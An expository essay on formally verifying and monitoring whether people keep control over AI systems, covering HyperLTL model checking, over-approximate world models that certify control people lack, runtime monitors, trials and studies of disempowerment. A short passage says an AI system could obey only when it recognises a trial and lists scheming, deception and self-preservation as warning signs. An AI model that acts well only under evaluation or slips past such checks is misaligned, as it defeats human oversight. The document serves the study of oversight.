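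Traces that run at different speeds are also hard to compare. In HyperLTL, traces advance together, so if a vote only delays the first night tram by a month, the formulas for influence count the delay as a different service. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems*, discuss a logic that can ignore such delays by letting either trace pause. Model checking for this logic is undecidable even for finite systems, so they adapt the game method for HyperLTL from the last section. The condition holds if the player who builds the matching traces wins, but a loss is inconclusive unless the formula has one of several special forms.

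Second-order HyperLTL can quantify over sets of traces as well as single traces. It can express common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People may need common knowledge to act together, for example to be confident that others will join a strike. Model checking for this logic is as hard as deciding which statements about natural numbers, sets of natural numbers and sets of those sets are true. *The Complexity of Fragments of Second-Order HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2025) studies a restricted version in which a rule builds each set step by step. Model checking for this version is easier, but still undecidable.

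### Models without loops

Verification takes much less computation if no trace can return to a state it has left. A modeller can put any model with a fixed time horizon in this form by adding the time step to each state and letting the last state repeat forever.

For such acyclic models, checking HyperLTL formulas with one alternation is in *NP* or *coNP*. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. For the lobbying condition, the certificate for "no" is a single record of services that no unlobbied council could have produced. It is short because a trace without loops has at most N different states, and checking that it has no partner takes polynomial time. The complexity rises with more alternations but never exceeds PSPACE.

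If the model is a tree, where paths never rejoin after they split, checking any fixed HyperLTL formula takes only logarithmic memory, even without guessing. But a tree can be much larger than an acyclic model of the same events. Suppose a town makes a yes-or-no decision every year for 35 years, and each decision affects only the following year. An acyclic model needs about 100 states, while a tree needs a separate branch for each of the 34 billion possible histories.

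Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026), in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures*, proved that model checking second-order HyperLTL also becomes decidable on these models. In the size of the model, the problem is in PSPACE for trees and EXPSPACE for acyclic models. If a rule builds up each set of traces step by step, polynomial time is enough for trees and exponential time for acyclic models. Formulas restricted in this way can still express common knowledge.

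A time horizon limits what the proof can guarantee. If a model ends after 35 years, a proof that people keep their influence throughout doesn't cover year 36. The model also can't show whether a lock-in still in place at year 35 is permanent or would have ended later.

### Adding probabilities

In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), someone chooses an action at each step, and the next state is drawn at random with known probabilities. A *scheduler* is a rule for choosing the actions. General logics for comparing traces of an MDP are undecidable.

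Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, connect this to the problem of planning for several agents who cannot see one another. In their example, two agents cross a four-by-four grid towards the same cell, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of going off course. The goal is to maximise the probability that one agent arrives before the other. Each agent needs a plan that depends only on its own position and past, but success depends on both agents. They prove that the general problem is undecidable even though each agent knows its own position exactly.

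For human influence, it may be enough to compare the probabilities of events under one or more schedulers, as *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) does, rather than compare individual traces step by step. Once the schedulers are fixed, a program can calculate each probability separately, without combining copies of the model.

One of Gerlach and colleagues' examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. The method is to toss the coin twice, use the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. Suppose the probability of heads can change from toss to toss but stays between 0.59 and 0.61. They used their program to show that the method need not produce heads and tails with equal probability, but that the two probabilities always differ by at most 0.1. The largest possible difference is about 0.04.

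The same approach can measure people's influence over the trams in polynomial time when the states are listed. The verifier fixes the AI system's policy, lets the scheduler represent everything people might do, and calculates the highest and lowest probabilities that night trams ever run. If these differ by at most 0.01, nothing people do can change the probability by more than one percentage point. With a single vote and a system that reverses 10 per cent of votes, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the difference is 0.8.

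This measure assumes that people can choose the best response to everything in the state, including facts they may not know, so it can overstate what they could achieve. A large difference at the start also doesn't show that people keep their influence later. To check whether they do, the verifier can repeat the calculation for every reachable state, which still takes polynomial time.

It is harder to decide whether a single scheduler can make many different events equally likely. This problem is PSPACE-hard in general, but the running time of Gerlach and colleagues' algorithm is exponential only in the number of events. On benchmarks that their method covers, it was orders of magnitude faster than tools for the general logics.

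### What AI can make cheaper

AI systems can now find difficult proofs, which could help with verification. A proof checker can confirm these proofs, so engineers don't have to trust the system that found them. Proving "no influence", for example, requires an invariant of pairs of states that excludes any difference in service. Finding a suitable invariant can take great ingenuity, but checking a proposed one is often much easier. Even many wrong proposals from an AI system would do no harm, because the checker would reject them. The engineers would still have to trust the world model and the specification.

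Better provers do not change the worst case. For models described by variables, checking a condition with one quantifier alternation is EXPSPACE-complete. If every true statement of this kind had a polynomial-length proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, the problem would be in NP, and therefore in PSPACE. But EXPSPACE contains problems that PSPACE does not. So for some models the condition holds, but every computer-checkable proof of it is too long to be practical, however good the prover is.

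This argument relies only on proved results. No new algorithm can overturn the separations between NL, PSPACE and EXPSPACE, because they follow from a 1960s theorem that programs with more memory can solve more problems.

Whether PSPACE problems can be solved in polynomial time is still unknown. If they can, formulas with one alternation can be checked in polynomial time on models that list their states. For models described by variables, the EXPSPACE result already rules out a polynomial-time method.

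## How a cautious world model can certify control that does not exist

No world model of a society will be exact, however much computation engineers use. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask, where feasible, for an over-approximation, which allows everything the real system might do and possibly more, including a range of human behaviour. This caution suits specifications that forbid bad events, but when a specification requires that people keep some control, it can lead to a valid proof that they have control they actually lack.

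### Extra traces and false alarms

Let T be the set of traces that the real system can produce, and M the set that the world model allows. The model is an over-approximation if T ⊆ M. In that case, if no trace in M violates a trace property, no trace in T does either, so a proof that the model satisfies the property also holds for the real system. This applies to every invariant and every LTL formula.

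A cautious model can cause false alarms. Suppose the engineers don't know how strong the water tank's pump is, so their model lets "fill" raise the level by one or two. The verifier may then report an overflow that the real pump could never cause. The engineers can examine the trace, see that it is impossible, and make the model more precise. A standard method called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates this cycle.

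Over-approximations also arise when modellers simplify. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) describes the usual method, which merges real states into groups and lets one group follow another if some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. The merged model keeps every real trace, but may also join pieces of different traces into new ones. In the paper's example, a counter x goes up or down by one at each step. If x starts at 0, it is odd after three steps, so it cannot be 0 then. But a model that records only whether x is negative, zero or positive contains the trace zero, positive, positive, zero. The CTL formula EX EX EX (x = 0), "some path has x = 0 after three steps", is therefore true of the model but false of the counter.

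### A veto that works only in the model

A charity lets an AI system pay its bills. Each payment appears on the treasurer's screen, and she can veto it. A payment can be in four states: proposed, vetoed, paid or cancelled. In reality, the AI system sends the order to the bank as soon as it proposes a payment, and the bank executes it before anyone can react. A veto goes into the records and changes nothing. The modellers, however, do not know how quickly the bank acts, so they allow for both possibilities:

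- Reality: proposed → paid, and proposed → vetoed → paid
- World model: the same two traces, and proposed → vetoed → cancelled

The model contains every real trace and one more, so it is an over-approximation, as the proposal asks. The specification is that the treasurer can still stop any payment on her screen:

AG (proposed → EF cancelled)

The verifier finds the path through "vetoed" to "cancelled" and certifies the system. The proof is correct, but the treasurer cannot stop any payment, because no real trace reaches "cancelled". "Influence somewhere" also holds in the model, because her veto decides whether the payment goes through when the bank is slow.

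When an extra trace violates an invariant, it raises an alarm that someone will investigate. Here the extra trace produces a certificate, which people have little reason to question. The less the modellers know, the easier the certificate is to obtain. The most cautious model lets every state follow every other, so every future always remains reachable in it.

Better physics would not solve this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues place models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics near the top of their scale of world models. A sound model can match every real step, but it may also include steps that cannot really happen. Adding detail may not solve the problem either. Piribauer and Zschuppe use CTL formulas they call switches, which can always be made true by one refinement of the model and false by another. For some infinite systems, such formulas exist however detailed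 the finite model already is, so a certificate that has held through several refinements may still fail at the next.

### What survives when traces disappear

In computer science, one system *refines* another if every trace of the first is also a trace of the second. Programmers use refinement to turn a loose specification into a program, step by step. Reality refines an over-approximate world model in the same sense.

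Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for exactly the *subset-closed* hyperproperties, meaning that if a system satisfies one, so does every system with only some of its traces. They also prove that all hypersafety properties are subset-closed. If reality, T, violates a hypersafety property, then T contains a finite set of trace beginnings that no system satisfying the property can have. Since T ⊆ M, the model has them too, so it also violates the property. So if the model satisfies the property, reality does too.

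An over-approximate model can therefore soundly prove that there is no influence, or at most ten bits of it. For example, it can show that a hostile official has no say in a decision, but it cannot show that the citizens have any say.

"Influence somewhere" is the opposite case. It needs only one suitable pair of traces, so removing traces can make it false but adding them cannot. A sound proof therefore needs an *under-approximation*, a model in which every trace is real.

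Conditions of the form "for every trace there is a trace" can generally be broken both by removing traces and by adding them. Suppose every trace must have a partner with the same bank speed and a different outcome. A system with the two traces (slow, paid) and (slow, cancelled) satisfies this. Removing (slow, cancelled) leaves (slow, paid) without a partner. Adding (fast, paid) to the original two also breaks the condition, because no other trace has a fast bank.

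| Condition | Survives removing traces? | Survives adding traces? | Model for a sound proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants, LTL, "no influence" | Yes | No | Over-approximation |
| "Influence somewhere" | No | Yes | Under-approximation |
| "Influence everywhere", AG EF p | No | No | Both |

### The refinement paradox

Security researchers encountered this problem decades ago. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate it with a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Someone who sees a 1 cannot deduce the secret, because the program could have output 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer implements this specification by always outputting the secret bit, the specification allows every trace of the new program, but the output reveals the secret. Mantel (2001) notes that most standard forms of refinement preserve safety and liveness properties but do not in general preserve information-flow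 properties.

This became known as the *refinement paradox*. Guttman, in *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example*, quotes the computer scientist Carroll Morgan's summary that refinement does not preserve ignorance. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explained that many security properties are "possibilistic", meaning that they require certain behaviours to be possible, so that "the system could have done otherwise". Given two traces, such a property typically requires a third that combines parts of both, and refinement may remove that third trace.

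Secrecy requires that the system could have behaved differently. Control requires that people could have acted differently and that this would have changed the result. Deleting traces can remove these alternatives, so a set of traces that had either property may lose it.

Guttman also describes a solution that A. W. Roscoe and others proposed for secrecy, which requires the system to look deterministic to the observer once the secret activity is hidden. Refinement then has no choices left to resolve in a way that reveals the secret. Guttman considers this too strict for most systems, because designers usually want some information to flow. A similar idea helps with the charity, though. Suppose the treasurer's action and the bank's speed together determine what happens to a payment. Some combinations that the model allows may then not exist in reality, but a veto at a given speed must have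 the same effect in reality as in the model. The two remaining uncertainties are which speeds occur and which actions the treasurer really has, and they need opposite treatment.

### Two roles for human choices

EF requires only that cancellation be possible, so it can hold just because the bank might be slow, even if the treasurer cannot ensure cancellation. The stricter formula ⟨⟨treasurer⟩⟩ F cancelled requires a strategy that works whatever the bank does. A fast bank defeats every strategy, so the verifier no longer issues the certificate. A cautious model of the bank is sound again, because each extra behavior it allows can only make the treasurer's task harder.

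Caution about what the treasurer can do is still unsound. Suppose she has no access to the system at weekends, but the modellers assume she can veto payments at any time, since people might do anything. The extra option makes it easier for the verifier to find a strategy for her, so it may certify that she controls weekend payments she cannot stop.

Human choices thus play different roles in proofs of safety and proofs of control. An ordinary safety proof must hold even if the treasurer vetoes at odd moments, approves everything or gives away her password, so including choices she can't actually make causes only false alarms. A proof of control instead relies on her being able to make certain choices. Computer scientists call open choices *demonic* when the proof must hold for all of them and *angelic* when it may use the most helpful one. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*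 attributes the refinement paradox to demonic choices, which someone can resolve in whatever way leaks the secret.

Under Definition B.1, the modeller has to label human actions to separate them from the bank's speed. Dalrymple and colleagues' instruction to check the specification for each "behaviour profile" of the people in the model adds another problem. If a profile fixes exactly what everyone does, the instruction, read literally, makes control impossible to certify, even for a system that obeys every veto. Suppose the treasurer always approves payments in one profile and always vetoes them in another. Every payment goes through in the first profile and none does in the second, but her choices never vary within either profile, so nothing there depends on them. Her influence appears only when the verifier compares the two profiles. The formal definition permits this comparison, but checking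 one profile at a time leaves it out.

### Proving that an option exists

One remedy is to under-approximate only the traces that must exist. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) does this for programs with infinitely many states. It uses the game in which one player builds the "for every" traces and the other answers with the "there is" traces. The game takes place on a merged model, where the first player may make any move the model allows. The second player may aim for a set of merged states only if she can reach it in the actual program from every real state in the current group, after every real move by her opponent. The paper proves that if she has a winning strategy, the property holds for the actual program. In the charity's case, she could not aim for "cancelled" after a veto, because the bank may already have paid.

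This soundness requires a lot of computation. The number of sets she might aim for grows doubly exponentially with the number of facts the merged model tracks, and each set needs a separate logical query to check whether she may aim for it. Beutner and Finkbeiner reduce the work by first assuming that every aim is allowed, then checking only the aims that a winning strategy uses. Their prototype, HyPA, verified two example properties, each relating a pair of small programs, in a few seconds. But if the second player loses, the result is inconclusive. Another tool, Hypra, tracks over- and under-approximations together. According to *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* (2025), its users have to supply invariants and can add hints about which traces to choose.

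A second remedy is to draw two kinds of steps in the model. A *may-step* connects one group of states to another if at least one real state in the first group can lead to the second, and a *must-step* connects them if every real state in the first group can. May-steps over-approximate the real system and must-steps under-approximate it. As *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) explains, a verifier uses must-steps to prove that a path exists and may-steps to prove something about all paths, and it swaps the two to refute such claims. The result can then be "true", "false" or "unknown". The step from "vetoed" to "cancelled" is only a may-step, so the verifier returns "unknown" when checking whether the treasurer can stop a payment.

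Must-steps can miss abilities that people have. Suppose a better bank responds to every veto by either blocking the payment or refunding it, depending on details that the merged state omits. The charity always keeps its money, but neither outcome follows from every real state, so the model has no must-step to "blocked" or to "refunded". *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction* (2012) describes *must hypertransitions*, which guarantee a step into a set of states without fixing which one. A must hypertransition to {blocked, refunded} would solve the problem here, but it would make the model more complicated.

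The third remedy is to keep separate models of what people might do and what they are able to do. The first would include the treasurer's possible mistakes. The second would include only actions that someone has confirmed, for example by having her veto a real payment. A modeller who is unsure about a step adds it to the first model, which is an over-approximation, but leaves it out of the second, which is an under-approximation, until someone does the work of confirming it. For a poorly understood society, the second model might contain so few options that the verifier could certify almost nothing. Like a list of locked-in states, it can also go out of date when the AI system changes.

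People also need to know enough to use their options. A treasurer with a working veto cannot reliably stop fraud if she cannot tell fraudulent bills from genuine ones. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) puts a lower and an upper bound on what a group can achieve when its members do not see everything. The upper bound rules out an ability if the group could not succeed even with full information, while the lower bound, if it holds, confirms the ability. If neither bound settles the question, the verifier again has to return "unknown".

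### Sets of probabilities

The world models in Definition B.1 return sets of probability distributions, which can express more than "possible" and "impossible". If the bank honours a veto with a probability between 0.6 and 0.95, the treasurer can count on at least 0.6. If the modellers are less sure and widen the range to 0–0.95, her guarantee falls to 0. A larger set is therefore more cautious, provided the verifier assumes the worst case for the bank's behaviour and lets the treasurer choose only among options she really has.

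Comparing probabilities is trickier. Suppose the treasurer's veto does nothing, but each payment goes through with an unknown probability between 0.2 and 0.8 because the bank's computers are unreliable. A verifier that measured influence by the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, 0.6, would count the bank's unreliability as the treasurer's influence. It should instead compare the probability of payment with and without a veto under the same distribution, just as it should compare only months with the same storms. The difference is then 0.

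Clarkson and Schneider point out that modellers often leave a choice open because they do not know its probabilities. If every set contained just one distribution, the model would leave no choices open and the refinement paradox would disappear. But the model would then have to get every probability right. It would also have to predict people, and predicting that the treasurer vetoes one payment in a hundred does not show whether she could veto any given payment.

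### Two systems that preserve control separately

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend splitting a large proof into smaller ones about individual components. This works well for invariants, because engineers can check each component while allowing the rest of the world to do anything, and connecting the components only removes behaviour. But a proof of control may rely on the behaviour that is removed.

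Suppose two AI systems manage the water tank, each with its own override button. In every step, the first system raises the level by one. The second then raises it by one if it has not yet risen in that step. The operator can cancel either action, but has time to press only one button per step.

The engineers check each system separately and assume the other could do anything. In both checks they find a trace where the operator presses the button and the level stays the same because the other system does nothing. If she does not press and the other system still does nothing, the level rises. Both systems therefore pass "influence somewhere". When the systems run together, cancelling the first makes the second act, and cancelling the second has no effect because the first has already acted. Whatever she does, the water rises by one level per step until the tank overflows.

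McLean analyses a case from security in which two systems that leak nothing on their own leak information when connected. Each system processes secret requests. When a public "cancel" signal arrives, a system with no request pending replies "nothing to cancel" half of the time. If both systems are fast enough, each on its own has always finished its requests before the signal arrives, so its replies reveal nothing about them. When the systems are connected so that each passes its finished requests to the other, a secret request circulates forever. It is always in one of the two, so they never both reply "nothing to cancel". If there is no secret request, both do so a quarter of the time, so someone who sees two such replies learns that there was none. The connected system leaks about a sixth of a bit per signal.

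McLean attributes the failure to feedback. Possibilistic properties require certain traces to exist, and two systems that constrain each other allow fewer traces. He proves that such properties still hold when systems run side by side without interacting, and often when one passes its output to the next. Influence is easier to lose, since the operator in the tank example loses the choice even though only the second system reacts to the first.

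Engineers often handle such interactions with *contracts*, which state what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) generalizes contracts so that they can also cover hyperproperties. In the tank example, the first system's contract would have to assume that nothing else refills the tank after a cancellation, and the engineers of the second system would have to guarantee this.

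## What can be detected by watching one actual history

Engineers can also check a system by watching it run. A *monitor* is a program that reads a system's states as they occur and reports when a specification has definitely failed or can no longer fail. It reads only what actually happens, so it cannot certify control because of a trace that exists only in a model. But this also limits it to the one history that actually occurs.

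### What finite observation can settle

*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) calls a finite beginning of a trace good for a property if every infinite continuation has the property, and bad if none does. A property is *monitorable* if every finite beginning has some extension that is good or bad. Otherwise the monitor can reach a point after which no further observation will settle whether the trace has the property.

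"The water tank never overflows" is monitorable because an overflow could refute it at any time, though no finite record can confirm it. "The tank is empty at some point" is also monitorable because a finite record can confirm it, though none can refute it. "The tank is empty again and again, forever" is not monitorable because no finite record can confirm or refute it.

For a hyperproperty, the monitor collects a finite set of finite traces. Later observations may lengthen these traces or add new ones. For a monitor that knows nothing about the system's workings, the conditions from earlier sections need the following evidence:

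| Condition | Evidence that refutes it | Evidence that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The tank never overflows | One finite trace | None |
| No influence over the trams | Two finite traces | None |
| At most ten bits of influence | 1,025 finite traces | None |
| Influence somewhere | None | Two finite traces |
| Influence everywhere, AG EF p | None | None |

People who want control hope to refute "no influence", which requires two traces with the same storms but different services. A monitor of one history has only one trace, so it can never establish that people have influence. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove a similar limit for monitors that observe AI agents one run at a time.

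One history provides some evidence about lock-in, but only in hindsight. If citizens replace their constitution in year 30, a new constitution was reachable throughout the first 30 years. If they never replace it, the record does not show whether they could have.

Conditions of the form "for every trace there is a trace" are harder still. Take the condition that every trace has a partner with the opposite tram service in every month:

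∀π. ∃π′. G (o_π ↔ ¬o_π′)

Suppose a monitor has 50 records of equal length. If the system can produce every conceivable trace, each record has its opposite. If the system has only these 50 traces, and the trams run on all of them in the month after the records end, none has an opposite. Collecting more records cannot rule out either possibility, no matter how many are added.

*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that this happens for every formula ∀π. ∃π′. G F in which F compares the current states of the two traces, with two exceptions. If F holds between every state and itself, each trace matches itself and the formula is always true. If some state has no possible match, a single trace that reaches that state refutes the formula.

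### Monitoring several runs

Monitors for hyperproperties need several traces. In *parallel monitoring*, a fixed number of runs advance side by side, and the monitor reads one step of all of them at a time. Security engineers can arrange this by running copies of a program with different secrets. In *sequential monitoring*, runs arrive one after another, with no limit on how many will come. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues show that hardly any formula with a quantifier alternation is monitorable in the sequential setting. If the number of traces is fixed in advance, the monitor can give a verdict once it has them all, but the verdict applies only to those traces, not to everything the system could do.

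For a safety condition on pairs of traces, the basic sequential algorithm stores every trace. When a new one starts, the monitor pairs it with itself and with each stored trace, in both orders, and runs a small automaton on each pair to look for a violation. After 1,000 traces it has checked a million pairs. Some conditions need much less work. For example, to check that all traces have the same tram service, the monitor can keep the first trace and compare every later one with it. If the condition applies only to traces with the same storms, the monitor has to keep one record for each sequence of storms.

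*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2018) treats monitoring as repeated model checking of a growing log. Merging the traces' common beginnings makes the log a tree, and merging their common endings as well makes it a smaller acyclic model, so the lower complexity of checking models without loops applies. If complexity is also measured in the length of the formula, the problem is PSPACE-complete for both kinds of log. Monitoring therefore takes far less computation than verifying a general model, and its main obstacle is a lack of traces.

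A few traces can be enough to expose a leak. Bonakdarpour noticed that a conference website listed two of his papers as pending but showed "not yet assigned" in the session column for only one. He learned both decisions early by comparing these entries with those for an accepted and a rejected paper from another conference.

No such set of runs exists for a society. *Monitoring hyperproperties with circuits* (2022) notes that existing methods assume, for example, that an execution can be restarted or that all executions are available. Engineers can restart an AI system, however. If they record its inputs and random numbers, they can run a copy on last month's data with the council's vote reversed. This shows what the AI system would have done, but not how residents, courts or other AI systems would have reacted.

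### Adding partial knowledge

A *gray-box* monitor combines observed traces with partial knowledge of which traces are possible. It outputs "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown", and it is sound if it gives a definite verdict only when that verdict holds for every possible continuation. Soundness alone does not make a monitor useful, because a monitor that always outputs "unknown" is sound.

Stucki and colleagues apply this to *data minimality*, the principle that a program should collect only data it uses. Their version requires that, for any two different values of an input, the program's output differs for some values of the other inputs. If the inputs are votes, the condition means that any change of vote can affect the output, which is close to requiring human influence.

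Suppose a program receives x and y and returns x, and a monitor observes that the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2) both give 1. From these observations alone, the monitor cannot rule out that changing y from 1 to 2 matters for some other x. If it also has the code, an automatic analysis can show that the change never matters, so the monitor reports a violation. Finite observation can confirm that a program meets the condition only if the number of possible inputs is finite. No program can decide the condition for all code, so the monitor must sometimes answer "unknown".

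An over-approximate world model cannot certify control, but it can support an alarm about lost influence. Suppose the charity's AI system has made a payment, and even a model that allows for slow banks contains no trace on which the treasurer's veto would have stopped it. Because the model includes every trace that is possible in reality, no such trace exists in reality either, and the treasurer lacked control over that payment.

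### Trials of human influence

Instead of restarting society, we can treat many similar deployments as separate traces. If two towns use the same tram system and have the same weather, but vote differently and get different services, that is evidence that voting influences the services. It is proof only if everything else outside human control is the same in both towns. This approach works less well for whole countries, because there are only about 200, and they trade with and copy one another and often use the same AI systems.

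A deliberate trial can detect the effect of votes without a perfect match. Suppose the council tosses a coin each month to decide its vote. If the vote has no effect on the trams, it has a one-half chance of matching the service each month, whatever the weather. A system that reverses 10 per cent of votes would produce about 18 matches in 20 months. If votes had no effect, 18 or more matches would occur in only about one in 5,000 such trials.

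Such a trial can still miss a loss of control:

- The persuasive tram system would pass, because a coin toss leaves it nobody to persuade. To detect it, the council would have to randomise something earlier, such as the briefing that members read before the system talks to them.
- A system could obey only when it recognises a trial. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of being evaluated among the capabilities that could enable a loss of control.
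- People will not toss coins over decisions with very high stakes. They can switch off an AI system in one district for a day, but this does not show that they could switch it off everywhere for good.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) lists several randomised trials of AI use. Two from 2025 studied the psychological effects of sustained interaction with AI, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. These two suggest that long trials are feasible, but they measured well-being rather than influence. A trial of influence would vary what people ask for and record whether they get it.

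Natural experiments use changes that nobody made for research. If an AI adviser stops working in one city, researchers can compare what its users can do without it to what people who never had an adviser can do. Oberman's disempowerment index needs such a comparison because it measures a person's prospects against what she could have achieved alone, and no record of her conversations contains both. Simulations can supply as many traces as researchers want, but those traces share the errors of the model that produced them.

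### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In the largest study of disempowerment in actual AI use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They ran most of their experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their measure is narrower than influence over society. They count a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

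Transcripts rarely reveal a user's values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". An AI that confirms a delusion is a severe case of potential reality distortion, for example. The main results were:

| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
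| Severe potential for distorted value judgements, or for distorted actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Below 1% |

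At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. The rates for actual distortion are probably too low, because users may never notice the harm or may not return to report it. The grading is also imprecise. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

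The study also tracked over 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of two new Claude models. The release is an imperfect natural experiment because the rise took months and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about ordinary errors. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 250 complaints about errors disappear, the same 20 make up 2.7 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent.

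Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more positively than average. This is some evidence for Oberman's assumption that reliance and approval go together, though the study did not compare the same user at different levels of reliance. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. Users' complaints are therefore a poor way to detect harm that users do not notice.

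None of these figures measures whether people are losing control. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow one person's reliance over time. It also defines disempowerment by what happens to people rather than by what they are able to do. Sharma and colleagues do not count someone as disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. By the same reasoning, Oberman's driver who can no longer find her own way is not disempowered as long as the directions are good, even though she could not protect herself if they became bad.

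### Indices of human influence

Other proposed measures apply to whole societies. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four numbers: the share of widely consumed culture created mainly by humans, the share of decisions about its distribution made by humans, the extent and depth of contact between humans compared with contact between humans and AI, and the diversity of what AI produces and selects. Nobody has yet published values for the index.

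Sahoo argues that people may not notice a loss of cultural influence, because culture shapes the preferences they would judge it by. An index that does not depend on complaints would help. But regulators would step in when one of the index's four numbers falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months. A slow enough decline would never trigger that alarm, and only diversity has a fixed minimum. The index also measures who makes decisions, not what those decisions depend on, so it could stay high while an AI system persuaded people into every choice.

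*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of effective human agency from 0 to 1, and treats a low value as describing a single state. A loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence, and no value on the scale can establish that.

### Whether early indicators are enough

People act on warning signs long before they have proof. The best case for relying on them comes from AI agents that repeat similar tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, had an agent carry out 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment, producing 357 traces. They tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. From 285 of the traces, they estimated how likely each risk level was to lead to a violation, such as a data leak. In communication tasks, even a mild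 risk level had an 85 per cent probability of leading to a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the probability stayed below 5 per cent at every level.

On the other 72 traces, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe traces. A language model that judged each step separately caught about half the violations and raised more false alarms.

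Much of this success may come from knowing the type of task. All 100 communication traces and 80 of 100 data-handling traces ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. In a test set with these proportions, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began would also catch 36 of 38 violations, with 4 false alarms. The labels are crude too, because they depend on which tools the agent used, not on whether it removed private data from an email.

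Either way, the predictions depend on hundreds of earlier traces whose endings are known. No such collection exists for societies that handed their institutions over to AI, although Kulveit and colleagues suggest studying past technological transitions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expresses hope that time-series or longitudinal methods could reveal disempowerment before its worst effects occur. But it warns that human control may shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have already ceded authority.

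Detection also depends on the choice of indicators. Chin and colleagues cite a proposal with seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that generalise wrongly, and drift in a model's behaviour. All seven concern the conduct of AI systems, so people could hand over decisions to systems that work as intended without any of them appearing. Chin and colleagues also list lagging indicators as one way control can fail, because people then respond to conditions that have already changed.

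Trials could show which indicators are reliable. If an index falls in towns or agencies where outcomes no longer follow people's instructions, and stays steady where they still do, it is a useful warning sign for similar institutions. The index can't be tested this way for society as a whole, because there is no second case to compare.

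## Cheaper conditions that are sufficient for retained control

No one can establish that people retain control by watching their society, and proving the exact condition for retained control may take too much computation. Engineers can instead prove a simpler condition that implies the exact one, but some systems under which people would have kept control fail the simpler condition.

### Staying where recovery is possible

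Suppose an AI system processes a town's benefit claims and manages the office's staff. The council wants to be able to switch it off and have clerks process claims by hand, which takes at least three trained clerks. Each year, every pair of trained clerks can train one newcomer. Then up to three clerks leave, including any that the AI system lets go. If the council trains as many newcomers as it can, the worst case looks like this:

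| Trained clerks now | In the following years |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 1 |
| 5 | 4, 3, 1 |
| 6 | 6, 6, 6, … |

An office with five clerks could work by hand today, but the council may be unable to preserve that ability. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calls such a state unrecoverable, because no future actions can prevent an eventual violation. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy can stay within the limits forever. In this example, it contains the states with six or more clerks.

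*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses the kernel to define an agent and describes how to compute the kernel. A program starts with all the acceptable states and deletes those where no available action is certain to lead to a remaining state. It repeats this until nothing changes. For the office, it deletes state 3, then 4, then 5, and stops. Actions use resources in that paper, and an agent can take only those it has the resources for. Likewise, a council that cannot pay for training has a smaller kernel.

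"There are always at least six clerks" is an *inductive invariant*, meaning that it holds at the start and no single step can make it false. A verifier can therefore check steps one at a time instead of exploring long traces. If the model consists of yes-or-no variables and the council follows a fixed rule, a single SAT query can check whether any step leads out of the region. Finding a suitable region can be much harder, but it need not be the whole kernel. "At least eight clerks" is also inductive, though it excludes offices with six or seven.

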